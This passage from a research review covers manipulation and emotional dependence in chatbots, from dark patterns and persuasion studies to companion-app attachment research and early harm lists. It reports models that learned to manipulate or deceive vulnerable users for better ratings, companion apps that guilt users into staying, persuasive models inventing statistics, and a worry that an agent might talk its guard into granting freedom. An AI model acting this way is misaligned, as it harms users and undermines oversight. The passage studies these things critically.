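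The climate comparison fits Fogg's writing but not his teaching, because he had students build the kind of technology he warned about. Tristan Harris, a former student who became a prominent critic of the technology industry, partly defended him. Harris said that a discipline of persuasion existed before Fogg and that Fogg never told students to manipulate people. But he also said that several people who took the ethics part of the course went on to found highly manipulative companies. In 1998, Fogg had called education the best approach to the ethics of persuasion, but it apparently didn't deter some of his own students, who were about as well educated on the subject as anyone.

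### Dark patterns

Research on dark patterns began with designers who objected to their own profession's work. Brignull, who has a doctorate in cognitive science, launched the website darkpatterns.org in August 2010. According to List Apart's *Dark Patterns*, the site was meant to name and shame deceptive interfaces and the companies that used them. Its categories included the "roach motel", which is easy to get into and hard to get out of, and "confirmshaming", which tries to make people ashamed of declining.

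Gray and colleagues brought the subject to an academic audience. They collected 118 examples, mostly from social media, blogs and news sites, and sorted them into five strategies:

- Nagging: Instagram asked users to turn on notifications and offered only "Not Now" and "OK".
- Obstruction: customers of Stamps.com had to phone during business hours to close an account.
- Sneaking: a sports shop added an item that the customer had not chosen to the basket.
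- Interface interference: an installer showed one option in grey, so that it looked disabled.
- Forced action: Windows 10 users with a pending update could not shut down without installing it.

The pleading chatbot comes closest to "toying with emotion", which Gray and colleagues place under interface interference. They also noticed a striking resemblance between the dark pattern strategies they identified and the persuasive strategies Fogg had recommended. Fogg's "tunneling", for example, leads users through a fixed sequence of steps, much as forced action does. The resemblance shows that you can tell little from a technique about whose interests it serves, though it doesn't show that designers learned the tricks from Fogg.

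Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, measured how common dark patterns were on shopping sites. Their program visited about 11,000 popular sites, put products in the basket and went to the checkout. It saved the text and grouped similar passages, which the researchers then inspected. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11 percent of those visited, and more popular sites were more likely to have them. On 183 sites they found deceptive messages. They also identified 22 companies that supplied ready-made dark patterns. The true numbers must be higher, since the program read only text and would have missed dark patterns that relied on colour or layout.

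Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested whether dark patterns work, using large samples chosen to resemble American adults. In the first experiment, participants answered questions about privacy, and the researchers then claimed to have signed them up for a data protection plan with a monthly fee after a free trial. The researchers explained afterwards that this was untrue. Some participants could simply accept or decline the plan. The mild design marked "Accept and continue" as recommended and offered "Other options" as the alternative, which led to a choice that included "I do not wish to protect my data or credit history". The aggressive design added more screens, with a countdown before people could continue, and a final prompt meant to change their minds. Strahilevitz (2022) gives the results in slides also titled *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*.

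| Design | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting dropouts as refusals | Expressed anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11% | 11% | 5.7% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% | 6.1% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% | 12.8% |

About 58 percent of those who accepted under the mild design did so because of the design, assuming it didn't lead anyone to refuse who would have accepted under the neutral one. Yet people shown the mild design were hardly angrier than those shown the neutral one. Strahilevitz concluded that mild dark patterns are the most insidious because companies lose almost nothing by using them. Rehani and colleagues' raters reacted similarly to sycophancy, distrusting obvious fawning but not quiet agreement.

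The second experiment, with 3,777 people, tested each trick separately. One was a double negative that asked whether people would prefer not to decline the plan. A third of those who saw it accepted by answering yes, but only half of them realized they had accepted. Raising the monthly price from $8.99 to $38.99 made no significant difference. Among people with at most a high-school education, dark patterns raised acceptance from 7.2 to 17.8 percent, while among people with a university degree it went from 17.8 to 22 percent. Participants may have taken a survey's offer less seriously than a real bill, and about three-quarters said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after the free month. The comparison between designs is still sound, because these limitations applied equally to every group.

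Strahilevitz proposed a remedy that does not depend on the designer's intent. Under his symmetry principle, a company that asks "Are you sure?" of people who decline an offer must ask the same of people who accept it. A chatbot that urged users to stay would have to urge them to leave just as often, which few companies would want.

### Manipulation by language models

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of dark patterns to chatbots in *DarkBench*, which cites Brignull, Gray and Mathur. The Long-Term Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that supports work on AI risk, helped pay for the research. The researchers wrote prompts to elicit six kinds of behaviour and had language models generate more, 660 in total. They put each prompt to 14 models and had three models judge the replies.

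| Behaviour | What the judges looked for | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarizing or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | Presenting itself as a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring its developer's products | 29% |
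| Sycophancy | Being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

The average was 48 percent, with models ranging from 30 to 61 percent. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary conversations, because the prompts were adversarial. Two of the categories also fit poorly with any definition of manipulation. A model that distorts a summary may have made a mistake, and a model that writes misinformation on request is not manipulating the person who asked. Without those two categories, the average would be about 39 percent. Kran and colleagues write that some models are explicitly designed to favour their developers' products, but replies alone cannot show that a model was designed to do this. The benchmark also did not test effects on users, which Luguri and Strahilevitz had added to the research on websites. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is now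 mainly of historical interest.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In roughly four out of ten, the app replied with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or writing as if it were physically holding them back. One app used none of these tactics, so companion apps do not have to behave this way.

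The researchers then tested the same tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, partly because people normally write very little after saying goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them more inclined to leave the app for good, especially when the language was needy or coercive. The mild dark patterns on websites, by contrast, provoked almost no backlash.

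This kind of audit cannot establish where the pleas came from. A company might have asked for them in its instructions to the model or rewarded long conversations during training, or the model might have learned them from romantic fiction.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training alone can teach a language model to manipulate users. They used reinforcement learning to train models on ratings from simulated users, similar to a thumbs-up in a chat app. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when that earned better ratings. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Further safety training and screening by another model helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler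 in others. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't measure how often commercial chatbots manipulate people.

### Large persuasion experiments

Early AI safety writers worried about a superintelligence that could talk people into anything. Recent experiments have tested how much ordinary models can change people's opinions. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic information about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64 percent of debates, excluding ties. Without that information, it had no clear advantage.

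In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Personalization mattered less than how developers trained and instructed the model. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence.

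Hackenburg and colleagues also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. Giving people facts looks like legitimate persuasion under the definitions above, but giving them invented statistics is deception, even without any appeal to guilt or fear. A person who changes her mind because of an invented statistic has used her judgment, but on false material. She is also unlikely to notice, as Jones and colleagues found when participants got no feedback.

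The results show that a developer who rewards a chatbot for persuasion may also get falsehoods, much as one who rewards it for approval may get flattery. They do not show that a chatbot can swing an election, because the participants had agreed to a political conversation, which most people do not seek out.

### When no designer drew the pattern

A person writes the text of a dark pattern on a website. One recipe site's only option for declining its newsletter was "No thanks, I'll have a microwave dinner tonight", and a regulator could in principle find the file containing that text and ask who approved it. When a model has learned to plead with users, there may be no such file, because the developer chose a score to maximize and the wording came from training.

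Manipulation by language models partly resembles earlier practice on the web, where companies tested rival designs on visitors and kept whichever sold more, without needing to know why it worked. But a person wrote each of those designs and could recognize a trick on reading it. A language model composes a new reply for every user, so a manipulative reply may reach someone before anyone else has read it.

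Targeted manipulation is therefore harder to detect. Mathur and colleagues could group similar messages because shops show everyone the same wording. Most testers would see nothing wrong with a model like the ones Williams and colleagues trained. If it manipulates only the 2 percent of users who are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 users has about a 13 percent chance of including none of them. Testers who invent their own conversations may be even more likely to miss the manipulation, unless they think to imitate vulnerable users.

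Fogg's theory can still assign responsibility in some of these cases. A company that trains a model to keep people talking intends to change their behaviour, even if it never imagined the plea, so the product inherits that intent. The theory is harder to apply to a company that trains only for answers that users judge helpful and gets manipulation as a by-product. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's test is more useful in that case, because it makes creators responsible for whatever they could reasonably have predicted. After the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a developer who trains on users' ratings should be able to predict that manipulation may result.

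Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, takes a similar approach. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under certain conditions. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour or have that effect, appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Despite the word "purposefully", the European Commission's 2025 guidelines say that the ban can cover systems that manipulate people without anyone having intended it. One example they give is a system that learned to manipulate people because doing so was rewarded in training on human feedback.

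The requirement of significant harm is a greater obstacle. One plea that keeps a user awake for ten more minutes would not meet it, though the same plea every night for a year might. Article 5 separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but this ban also requires that significant harm be at least reasonably likely. Loneliness is not on the list, so a lonely adult would have to argue that it counts as a specific social situation.

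## Emotional attachment and dependence

Lonely Americans could find artificial company on the radio long before companion chatbots existed. In a 1956 essay, the sociologists Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl described *The Lonesome Gal*, a programme in which an unnamed woman addressed the listener as her lover, told him he looked tired and offered him rest and understanding. Thousands of men wrote to her proposing marriage.

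Horton and Wohl called such a bond a para-social relationship, which they defined as a "seeming face-to-face relationship between spectator and performer" (quoted in Reagle's *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*). They thought it complemented an ordinary social life for most people, and became pathological only if it replaced all other relationships, or if the viewer defied reality and expected the performer to return the feeling. As AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction* points out, their essay drew on observation of radio and television personalities, not on experiments. The essay therefore did not measure how often the bond was harmful.

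A chatbot only partly fits their definition. The Lonesome Gal said the same thing to everyone, while a chatbot's reply depends on what the user has just written and perhaps on messages from last month. The relationship is still one-sided in another way, because losing it can hurt the user but, as far as anyone knows, not the chatbot.

### What each word requires

Writers on chatbots often use "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" interchangeably, but each word makes a different claim and needs different evidence.

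| Word | Meaning | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Parasocial relationship | A lasting one-sided bond with a performer or character | The person feels acquainted with someone who does not know them |
| Attachment | A bond with a particular figure who provides security | The person seeks to be near the figure, turns to it in distress, explores more confidently because of it and suffers when separated from it |
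| Reliance | Using something for a purpose, such as reassurance | A record of what the person uses it for and how often |
| Emotional dependence | Needing a chatbot for comfort or company to a degree that harms the person or is hard to stop | The need itself, and either harm or failed attempts to stop |
| Addiction | Loss of control over a behaviour that continues despite serious harm | Lasting impairment of daily life, with no better explanation |

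The four signs of attachment come from attachment theory, which began with infants and their carers. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, contrasts them with liking or frequent use. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening for amusement relies on it for that but may not be attached to it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* makes a similar point about dependence, that the same amount of use can reflect casual enjoyment in one person and a struggle to manage distress in another.

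Addiction has the strictest test. In 2017 Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues proposed in the journal *Addiction* that a behavioural addiction must cause significant harm or distress, impair the person's functioning and persist over time. They excluded behaviour that another disorder explains better and behaviour that is a way of coping. The coping exclusion matters here because someone who talks to a chatbot all night may be coping with loneliness. It is also contestable, because some people who drink to cope become alcoholics.

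### Robot pets and relational agents

In her 1997 book *Affective Computing*, Rosalind Picard, an engineer at MIT, set out a research programme for computers that recognise, express or influence emotions. Her chapter on potential concerns describes harms that could occur even if the user never grew fond of the machine. Computers that read people's feelings could invade their privacy and help others manipulate them, and a machine that acted on its own emotions might be as dangerous as HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

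A later experiment is more relevant to dependence. In 2002 Klein, Moon and Picard had 70 people play a computer game rigged to stall. The computer then acknowledged some players' frustration and sympathised with them, and those players kept playing longer than players who received no sympathy. The researchers wanted to relieve frustration, but their result also suggests that sympathy from a machine can lead people to use it for longer.

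*Hardware companions?* (2003), by Friedman, Kahn and Hagman, analysed 6,438 messages from online forums for owners and enthusiasts of AIBO, Sony's robot dog. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the dog as technology, but 60 percent also attributed mental states to it and 59 percent described some social rapport with it. Few thought that it deserved respect, had rights or could be blamed for anything. Zhou and colleagues later found a similar pattern in pooled experiments, where people were less morally engaged with machines than with people but confided in both about as readily. Forum members were probably keener on AIBO than the average owner, so the percentages may not apply to other owners.

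The same research group hoped that robot pets would help people, and in 2002 it was investigating whether AIBO could give older people some of the benefits of a real pet when illness or housing prevented them from keeping one (University of Washington, *Researchers studying whether a robot dog is kids best friend*, 2002). In 2008, Banks, Willoughby and Banks reported a trial of this idea with 38 nursing-home residents. Weekly visits from either AIBO or a living dog reduced loneliness compared with no visits, with no significant difference between the two. With about 13 people per group, the trial was too small to show that they were equally effective.

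*Social and moral relationships with robotic others*, by the AIBO researchers, warns that people respond to robots quickly and powerfully, but that the relationship may be psychologically impoverished, especially morally. The philosopher Robert Sparrow went further in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, calling robot pets "ersatz companions" and arguing that owners could benefit much from them only by deluding themselves about what they were. This objection has little force when the person knows what the pet is, as with a nursing-home resident who knowingly plays along and feels better.

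Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard coined the term "relational agent" for a program designed to form a long-term social and emotional relationship with its user. They built one, an animated exercise adviser called Laura, and *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (2005) reports a month-long test of it with 101 people. One group used a version of Laura with small talk, empathy and other relationship-building techniques. A second group got the same advice from a version without those techniques, and a third had no agent.

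After four weeks, users of the sociable Laura liked, respected and trusted her more than users of the other Laura did, and had a stronger desire to continue working with her. At the end they were also more likely to choose the farewell "Take care Laura, I'll miss you" over a plain goodbye. But they did not exercise significantly more. Bickmore and Picard counted the wish to continue as a success, which makes sense for a health programme that people tend to abandon. A company that sells subscriptions to a companion would earn money from the same wish whether or not the user benefited.

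Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at MIT, spent years watching children and older people with robots, and described this fieldwork in *Alone Together* (2011). In one study, she and her colleagues introduced 60 children to Cog and Kismet, two sociable robots at MIT. In a nursing home, she saw a woman who had lost a child confide in Paro, a robot seal that seemed to follow what she was saying. The seal comforted the woman, but Turkle was troubled that it understood nothing about death or the woman's life. Turkle also noticed that children grew attached to toys such as the Tamagotchi because the toys needed feeding and attention. Fieldwork like hers can show how a bond forms, but not how often it does harm. *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Turkle likewise criticized chatbots for offering "pretend empathy", and cited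 interviews with parents whose children believed there was a person inside the device.

In a 2012 chapter on the dangers of "unidirectional emotional bonds", the roboticist Matthias Scheutz warned that companies could exploit people's attachment to robots, for instance by having a robot persuade its owner to buy things. He collected cases of people who grew attached to machines that could not care about them. Some owners of Roomba vacuum cleaners did the cleaning themselves to give the robot a rest. An army colonel stopped a test of a mine-clearing robot because he found it inhumane to watch the damaged machine drag itself along. Neither machine had been built to win affection, so Scheutz expected people to form much stronger bonds with machines that were. He considered making robots signal constantly that they are machines without feelings, but doubted that this would be enough.

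By 2012, researchers had described the bond, shown in a controlled trial that designers could strengthen it, and predicted that companies might exploit it. They had not shown that a conversational machine made anyone dependent.

### Replika users

That evidence began to appear with Replika, a companion app launched in 2017. Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 Reddit posts about mental health, written by Replika users between 2017 and 2021. They built their categories from what users wrote rather than testing a hypothesis. Their paper came out online in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, but all the posts predated ChatGPT.

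"Too Human and Not Human Enough" found that Replika benefited users, but that some became emotionally dependent on it and were harmed as a result. Their dependence resembled a troubled human relationship more than a compulsive gaming habit, because they felt that the chatbot had its own needs and emotions, which they had to attend to. Turkle had seen children respond in much the same way to toys that demanded care. Such a user may keep talking to the chatbot after she stops enjoying it because she feels guilty about leaving. The researchers selected posts about mental health, so the study can't establish how common this harm was.

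Other Replika users reported large benefits. Maples and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 students who used the app. Dolan notes that 90 percent reported loneliness and 90 percent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. A few credited it with stopping them from thinking about suicide. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites this survey as a reason not to remove empathy from chatbots for everyone, since a reply that comforts one user may make another dependent. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether these students would have found support elsewhere.

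### Loneliness over days, weeks and months

Experiments support the claim that chatbots relieve loneliness in the short term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot every day for a week. Participants felt less lonely after each session than before it, and significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. The researchers analysed only people who completed all seven days, which would bias the results in the chatbot's favour if those who disliked it dropped out.

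*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a longer trial, in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups for four weeks. Each group combined one way of talking to ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or whatever the user liked). A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the four outcomes that the researchers registered in advance and measured with questionnaires: loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

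Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent, which is some evidence against the common assumption that confiding in a chatbot creates dependence. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence. Voice at first seemed better than text for both loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank at high levels of use, especially with the neutral voice.

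The best-known finding is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, and reported more problematic use. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare kinds of chatbot use but cannot show whether four weeks with ChatGPT is better or worse than four weeks without it.

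Longer-term evidence suggests that loneliness and chatbot use each increase the other. *Do AI companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a summary on an app company's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Greater use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and lonelier people also turned to chatbots more. Following the same people over time rules out some explanations that a single survey cannot, but a bereavement or a move to a new city could still increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

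An August 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* found that people who disclosed most to AI companions had the lowest well-being, particularly if they had few people to talk to. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) concludes that confiding in a chatbot has the opposite effect from confiding in a friend. The association alone does not establish this effect, because people who already feel terrible have more to confide.

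*Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research by Gupta, Saxena and Kataria. They started with public comments by Replika users, one of whom wrote that her stress had almost disappeared, and another that he hardly had time left for his friends. They then had 167 students read about a conversation with a chatbot that showed either high or low emotional intelligence. The more empathetic chatbot raised students' scores for psychological well-being but lowered their scores for social well-being, and feeling close to the chatbot accounted for both effects. In a second experiment, with 350 students, the effects were larger when participants imagined the chatbot sitting beside them in augmented reality.

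This is a plausible account of how a companion could both help and isolate someone, but the students only imagined the conversations and reported how they expected to feel about other people. Nobody observed whether they saw their friends less. The comments from real users are better evidence that companions can comfort people and can isolate them, but different users reported the two effects, so the comments don't show that the comfort caused the isolation.

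### When a companion changes

Companies can alter a companion overnight, which gives researchers a natural experiment on attachment. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which De Freitas and colleagues compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each of two updates. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users found colder than GPT-4.

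| Across 54,861 posts | Replika forum | ChatGPT forum |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Some anger is normal when a company removes a paid feature, but users also wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else", which is how people describe losing a companion. The larger change on the Replika forum fits this reading, since Replika sells intimacy and ChatGPT is a general assistant. De Freitas acknowledged that Reddit users are not typical, and that words such as "depressed" in a post are not a clinical assessment. He does not consider attachment to an AI a problem in itself, because it can give people security and make them more resilient, but he sees a danger that a company's decisions can then hurt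 them.

Clinicians have interpreted the same distress differently. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares the reactions of Replika users in 2023 to withdrawal, and suggests a pattern similar to behavioural addiction, even if doctors could not diagnose an addiction. Grief and withdrawal can look alike in a forum post, but a person in withdrawal should feel better with any chatbot that provides the same experience, whereas a grieving person wants the one they lost. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, a 2026 editorial, proposes testing whether difficulty adapting to the loss of one particular AI relationship predicts lasting distress. It presents this as a hypothesis, not a recognised syndrome.

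### The dispute over "addiction"

Some researchers think the term already fits. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) argues that a behavioural-addiction framework can explain how intensive use might destabilise vulnerable people, although it is a viewpoint and not a study of patients. The University of British Columbia's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that Karen Shen and colleagues at the university found people whose chatbot use disrupted their daily lives. The researchers suggested that chatbot design was partly to blame.

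Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* describes an analysis of 318 posts by teenagers. Across the posts as a whole, the researchers found all six components of a widely used model of addiction: conflict, salience (the activity dominates a person's life), withdrawal, tolerance (needing more and more), relapse and mood modification. No single teenager necessarily showed all six. One may have relapsed, another may have felt anxious without the chatbot and a third may have used it to cheer up, without any of them being addicted. The posts do show that some teenagers tried to stop and could not, which is enough for concern about emotional dependence.

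The most careful answer to these claims is a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Impram, Szabo and colleagues, which Dolan describes. They examined what 12 original studies of social robots and chatbots from 2010 to 2025 had measured. They concluded that people form personally meaningful connections with these machines, but that the studies do not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. People's involvement ranges widely, and the reviewers rejected the idea of a single path from warm feelings to a disorder. They also criticised researchers for grouping together physical robots, scripted chatbots and language models, which offer different kinds of company.

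Much of their argument is that measures labeled "attachment" may measure something else. Researchers may ask users whether a chatbot feels like a friend and call the total score "attachment", but friendship is only company unless the chatbot also serves the four functions in the table above. In *Exploring Emotional Connections*, Mitchell and Jeon had found the same weakness in 30 studies of robots, which rarely drew on established theories of attachment. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review, cites a definition of AI addiction that combines "excessive attachment" with difficulty in stopping, which makes attachment part of addiction.

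The AI Attachment Scale, a recent questionnaire that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 people, measures emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. It does not directly measure whether people suffer when separated from the AI or explore more confidently because of it.

Impram and colleagues lost the records of the original search for their review, so they had to recheck every included study, and they describe the resulting set as incomplete. Two of the 12 studies were preprints. A different selection might have contained stronger evidence. But Yan (2026) reached a similar judgment about a larger collection in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, rating 16 of 22 empirical studies as lower-leverage evidence and the other six as moderate. Yan also did not keep complete search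 records, and selected and rated all the studies alone.

The reviewers conclude only that evidence is missing, which leaves open whether some users are attached or addicted. Their conclusion also doesn't cast doubt on most of the reported harm, because a person who loses sleep, neglects friends or grieves over an update has been harmed whether or not a psychiatrist would call it addiction. The label matters more for treatment and for claims about how many people are ill.

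### A study that could settle it

Attachment and addiction would need different kinds of study. To test attachment, researchers could recruit people who have used the same companion for months and randomly assign them, for a week, to their usual companion, an equally capable chatbot with no memory of them, or no chatbot. During that week, participants would do something stressful, such as giving a speech. If the usual companion calmed them better than the chatbot with no memory of them, it would be acting as a safe haven. If they took on harder tasks when they knew they could return to it, it would be acting as a secure base. Researchers would also record whether participants sought it out when other company was available, and whether they missed it even with a good substitute. People who did equally well with the substitute would be relying on chatbots without being attached to a particular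 one.

A study of addiction to AI companions would have to start before people first used one and follow them for at least a year, with records of actual use and interviews by clinicians who had not seen those records. A questionnaire alone would mislead because, if addiction is rare, most of the people it flags will not be addicted. If 1 percent of users are addicted, a questionnaire that identifies 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else would flag about 9 addicted people and 50 others in every 1,000 users.

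The study would also have to be large. If the rate were 1 percent, the OpenAI and MIT trial would have included about ten affected people, or roughly one in each of its nine groups. Estimating such a rate to within 0.3 percentage points would take about 4,200 participants. Yet even a rare problem could affect many people. Boles cites a poll in which 27 percent of Americans said they used chatbots for personal matters. If that is about 70 million adults, 1 percent would be 700,000 people.

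To find out whether the use causes the harm, researchers could randomly offer some heavy users help in cutting down. In a similar study of smartphones, *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people limit their own future use. People then spent less time on their apps, which suggests they had been using them more than they wanted to. With companion chatbots, researchers would also check whether participants slept better, worked better and saw more of their friends after cutting down. If they did, their use had probably been harming them, but if they became lonelier and did not recover, it had probably been helping them cope.

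## Early lists of language-model harms

Research on how people respond to machines was first applied to language models mainly in harm taxonomies, structured lists of the ways a technology may cause harm. Most of the people who wrote them worked on ethics or the social effects of technology, often at the companies building the models.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), an influential early paper, was more an argument than a list. It explained why readers find meaning in text that a program has generated. People understand one another partly by guessing what the other person knows and intends. They do the same when they read a stranger's writing or a language model's output, although Bender and colleagues held that no intention lies behind the model's output. They cited two earlier works on this habit: a 1994 paper by Nass and colleagues on computers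 as social actors, and Weizenbaum's 1976 book.

They wrote that the habit, combined with fluent text, raises the potential for automation bias. But they gave no source for the term and hardly developed the point, since most of the harms they described come from prejudice in the training data or from people who misuse a model. In their best example of misplaced trust, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a machine translation program translated the "good morning" in his Facebook post as "attack them" in Hebrew. Someone who cannot read the original cannot check a fluent translation against it.

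The linguist Emily Bender wrote the paper with members of Google's AI ethics team, according to Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021). Timnit Gebru, who co-led that team, said in December 2020 that Google had fired her after a dispute over the paper.

### Harms from treating a model as human

In December 2021, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues published a much fuller list in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, with 21 risks in six areas. The fifth area, "Human-Computer Interaction Harms", covers harms from users who trust a model too much or treat it as human. All 23 authors worked at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, and three also had university affiliations. One author, Myra Cheng, later led the 2026 study in Science on sycophantic advice.

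| Entry | Label | Evidence in the report's appendix |
|---|---|---|
| "Anthropomorphising systems can lead to overreliance or unsafe use" | Anticipated | One study, by Kim and Sundar (2012) |
| "Creating avenues for exploiting user trust, nudging or manipulation" | Anticipated | Two studies of chatbots and one of negotiating programs |
| "Promoting harmful stereotypes by implying gender or ethnic identity" | Observed | Four works, mostly on voice assistants and other virtual characters |

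Researchers still had to establish how likely an "anticipated" risk was and when it would be a significant concern, whereas an "observed" risk was a well-documented problem that needed a remedy. "Anticipated" was a fair label for overreliance on language models, since few members of the public had talked to one in 2021. But readers could easily take it to mean that overreliance itself was speculative, when human factors researchers had been measuring it for about 30 years.

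Weidinger and colleagues illustrated the first entry with an anxious user who asks for help and a model that claims to be a fully qualified therapist. They reasoned that when a model talks like a person, users expect it to have other human abilities, such as empathy and rational thought, and then trust it with tasks it cannot do. They added that this can happen even when users don't believe the model is human, citing Kim and Sundar's idea of mindless anthropomorphism. They described Kim and Sundar's experiment as a comparison of more and less human-like chatbots, but the experiment used a health website with a human-like agent on the page.

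The entry cites none of the experiments on automation, so it presents overreliance as a result of seeming human. Students in Skitka's experiment followed incorrect instructions from a plain flight-simulator aid, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues later found that people did not trust a more human-like chatbot more overall. A developer who followed the entry would make the model sound less human, which might leave most of the overreliance in place.

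The second entry is mostly about privacy. Users may confide in a chatbot because it seems human, or because it seems human enough to talk to but will not judge them. The entry cites a 2019 experiment in which people disclosed more to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. The negotiating programs had learned to deceive although nobody designed them to.

Emotional dependence has no entry of its own. Weidinger and colleagues came closest, warning that companies could use what people reveal about their emotions to build addictive applications, and that chatbots might encourage excessive use, as video recommendations do. Sycophancy appears only under stereotypes, as the "yea-sayer" effect, a term Emily Dinan and colleagues had used for a chatbot agreeing with a user who brings up a harmful stereotype.

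Weidinger and colleagues wrote that research on people's interaction with powerful conversational agents was "sparse", partly because HCI researchers had little access to such systems. This excuses the researchers more than the companies that owned the models, which could have given them access.

### Manipulation as a fault in training

In *Alignment of Language Agents* (March 2021), Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind treated manipulation as a problem of alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what people want. They challenged the view of Amodei and colleagues that a system that only produces text can do little harm. Their main concern was misspecification, in which designers reward one thing while hoping for another.

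Under their definition, a language agent manipulates a person if the person responds in a way that benefits the agent, and does so for at least one of three reasons:

- The agent has bypassed the person's rational deliberation.
- The person has adopted a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or misplaced guilt.
- The agent imposes a cost on the person for not doing what it says.

The benefit can be a higher reward in training. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything or the person to end up worse off. Kenton and colleagues accepted that it might be too broad, since it could cover frightening pictures of what smoking does to the body, but they preferred to know about such cases.

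When the companion chatbot tells a departing user it will be lonely, the plea is manipulation if its developer rewarded long conversations, because guilt keeps her there and training rewarded that result. If the chatbot merely copied the line from romantic fiction, it gains nothing when she stays, and Kenton and colleagues would class the plea as an error. The distinction helps developers because they can inspect the objective they set, but the user feels equally guilty in both cases.

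They worried most that an agent might talk a human guard into giving it more freedom, or that training might reward an agent for manipulating the people who rate it. They listed compliments and praise among the manipulation techniques, so the second possibility closely resembles the sycophancy that researchers later traced to preference training. As one remedy, they suggested having someone other than the person in the conversation judge the agent's behaviour. That judge would not be the one being flattered, but Sharma and colleagues later found that outsiders can also prefer a persuasive falsehood.

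Kenton and colleagues took their account of manipulation from moral philosophy and their account of deception from research on animal signals, and cited neither Fogg nor the work on dark patterns. They also reported that nobody had yet investigated how to measure manipulation by language agents.

Kenton and colleagues left "undue trust" in a system outside their scope because they were concerned with faults in what designers specify. Weidinger and colleagues left out risks that depend on capabilities several years away, and referred readers to Kenton and colleagues for some of them. Overreliance ended up on the ethics list partly because the two groups, who were colleagues, had divided the work.

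### Overreliance in the GPT-4 system card

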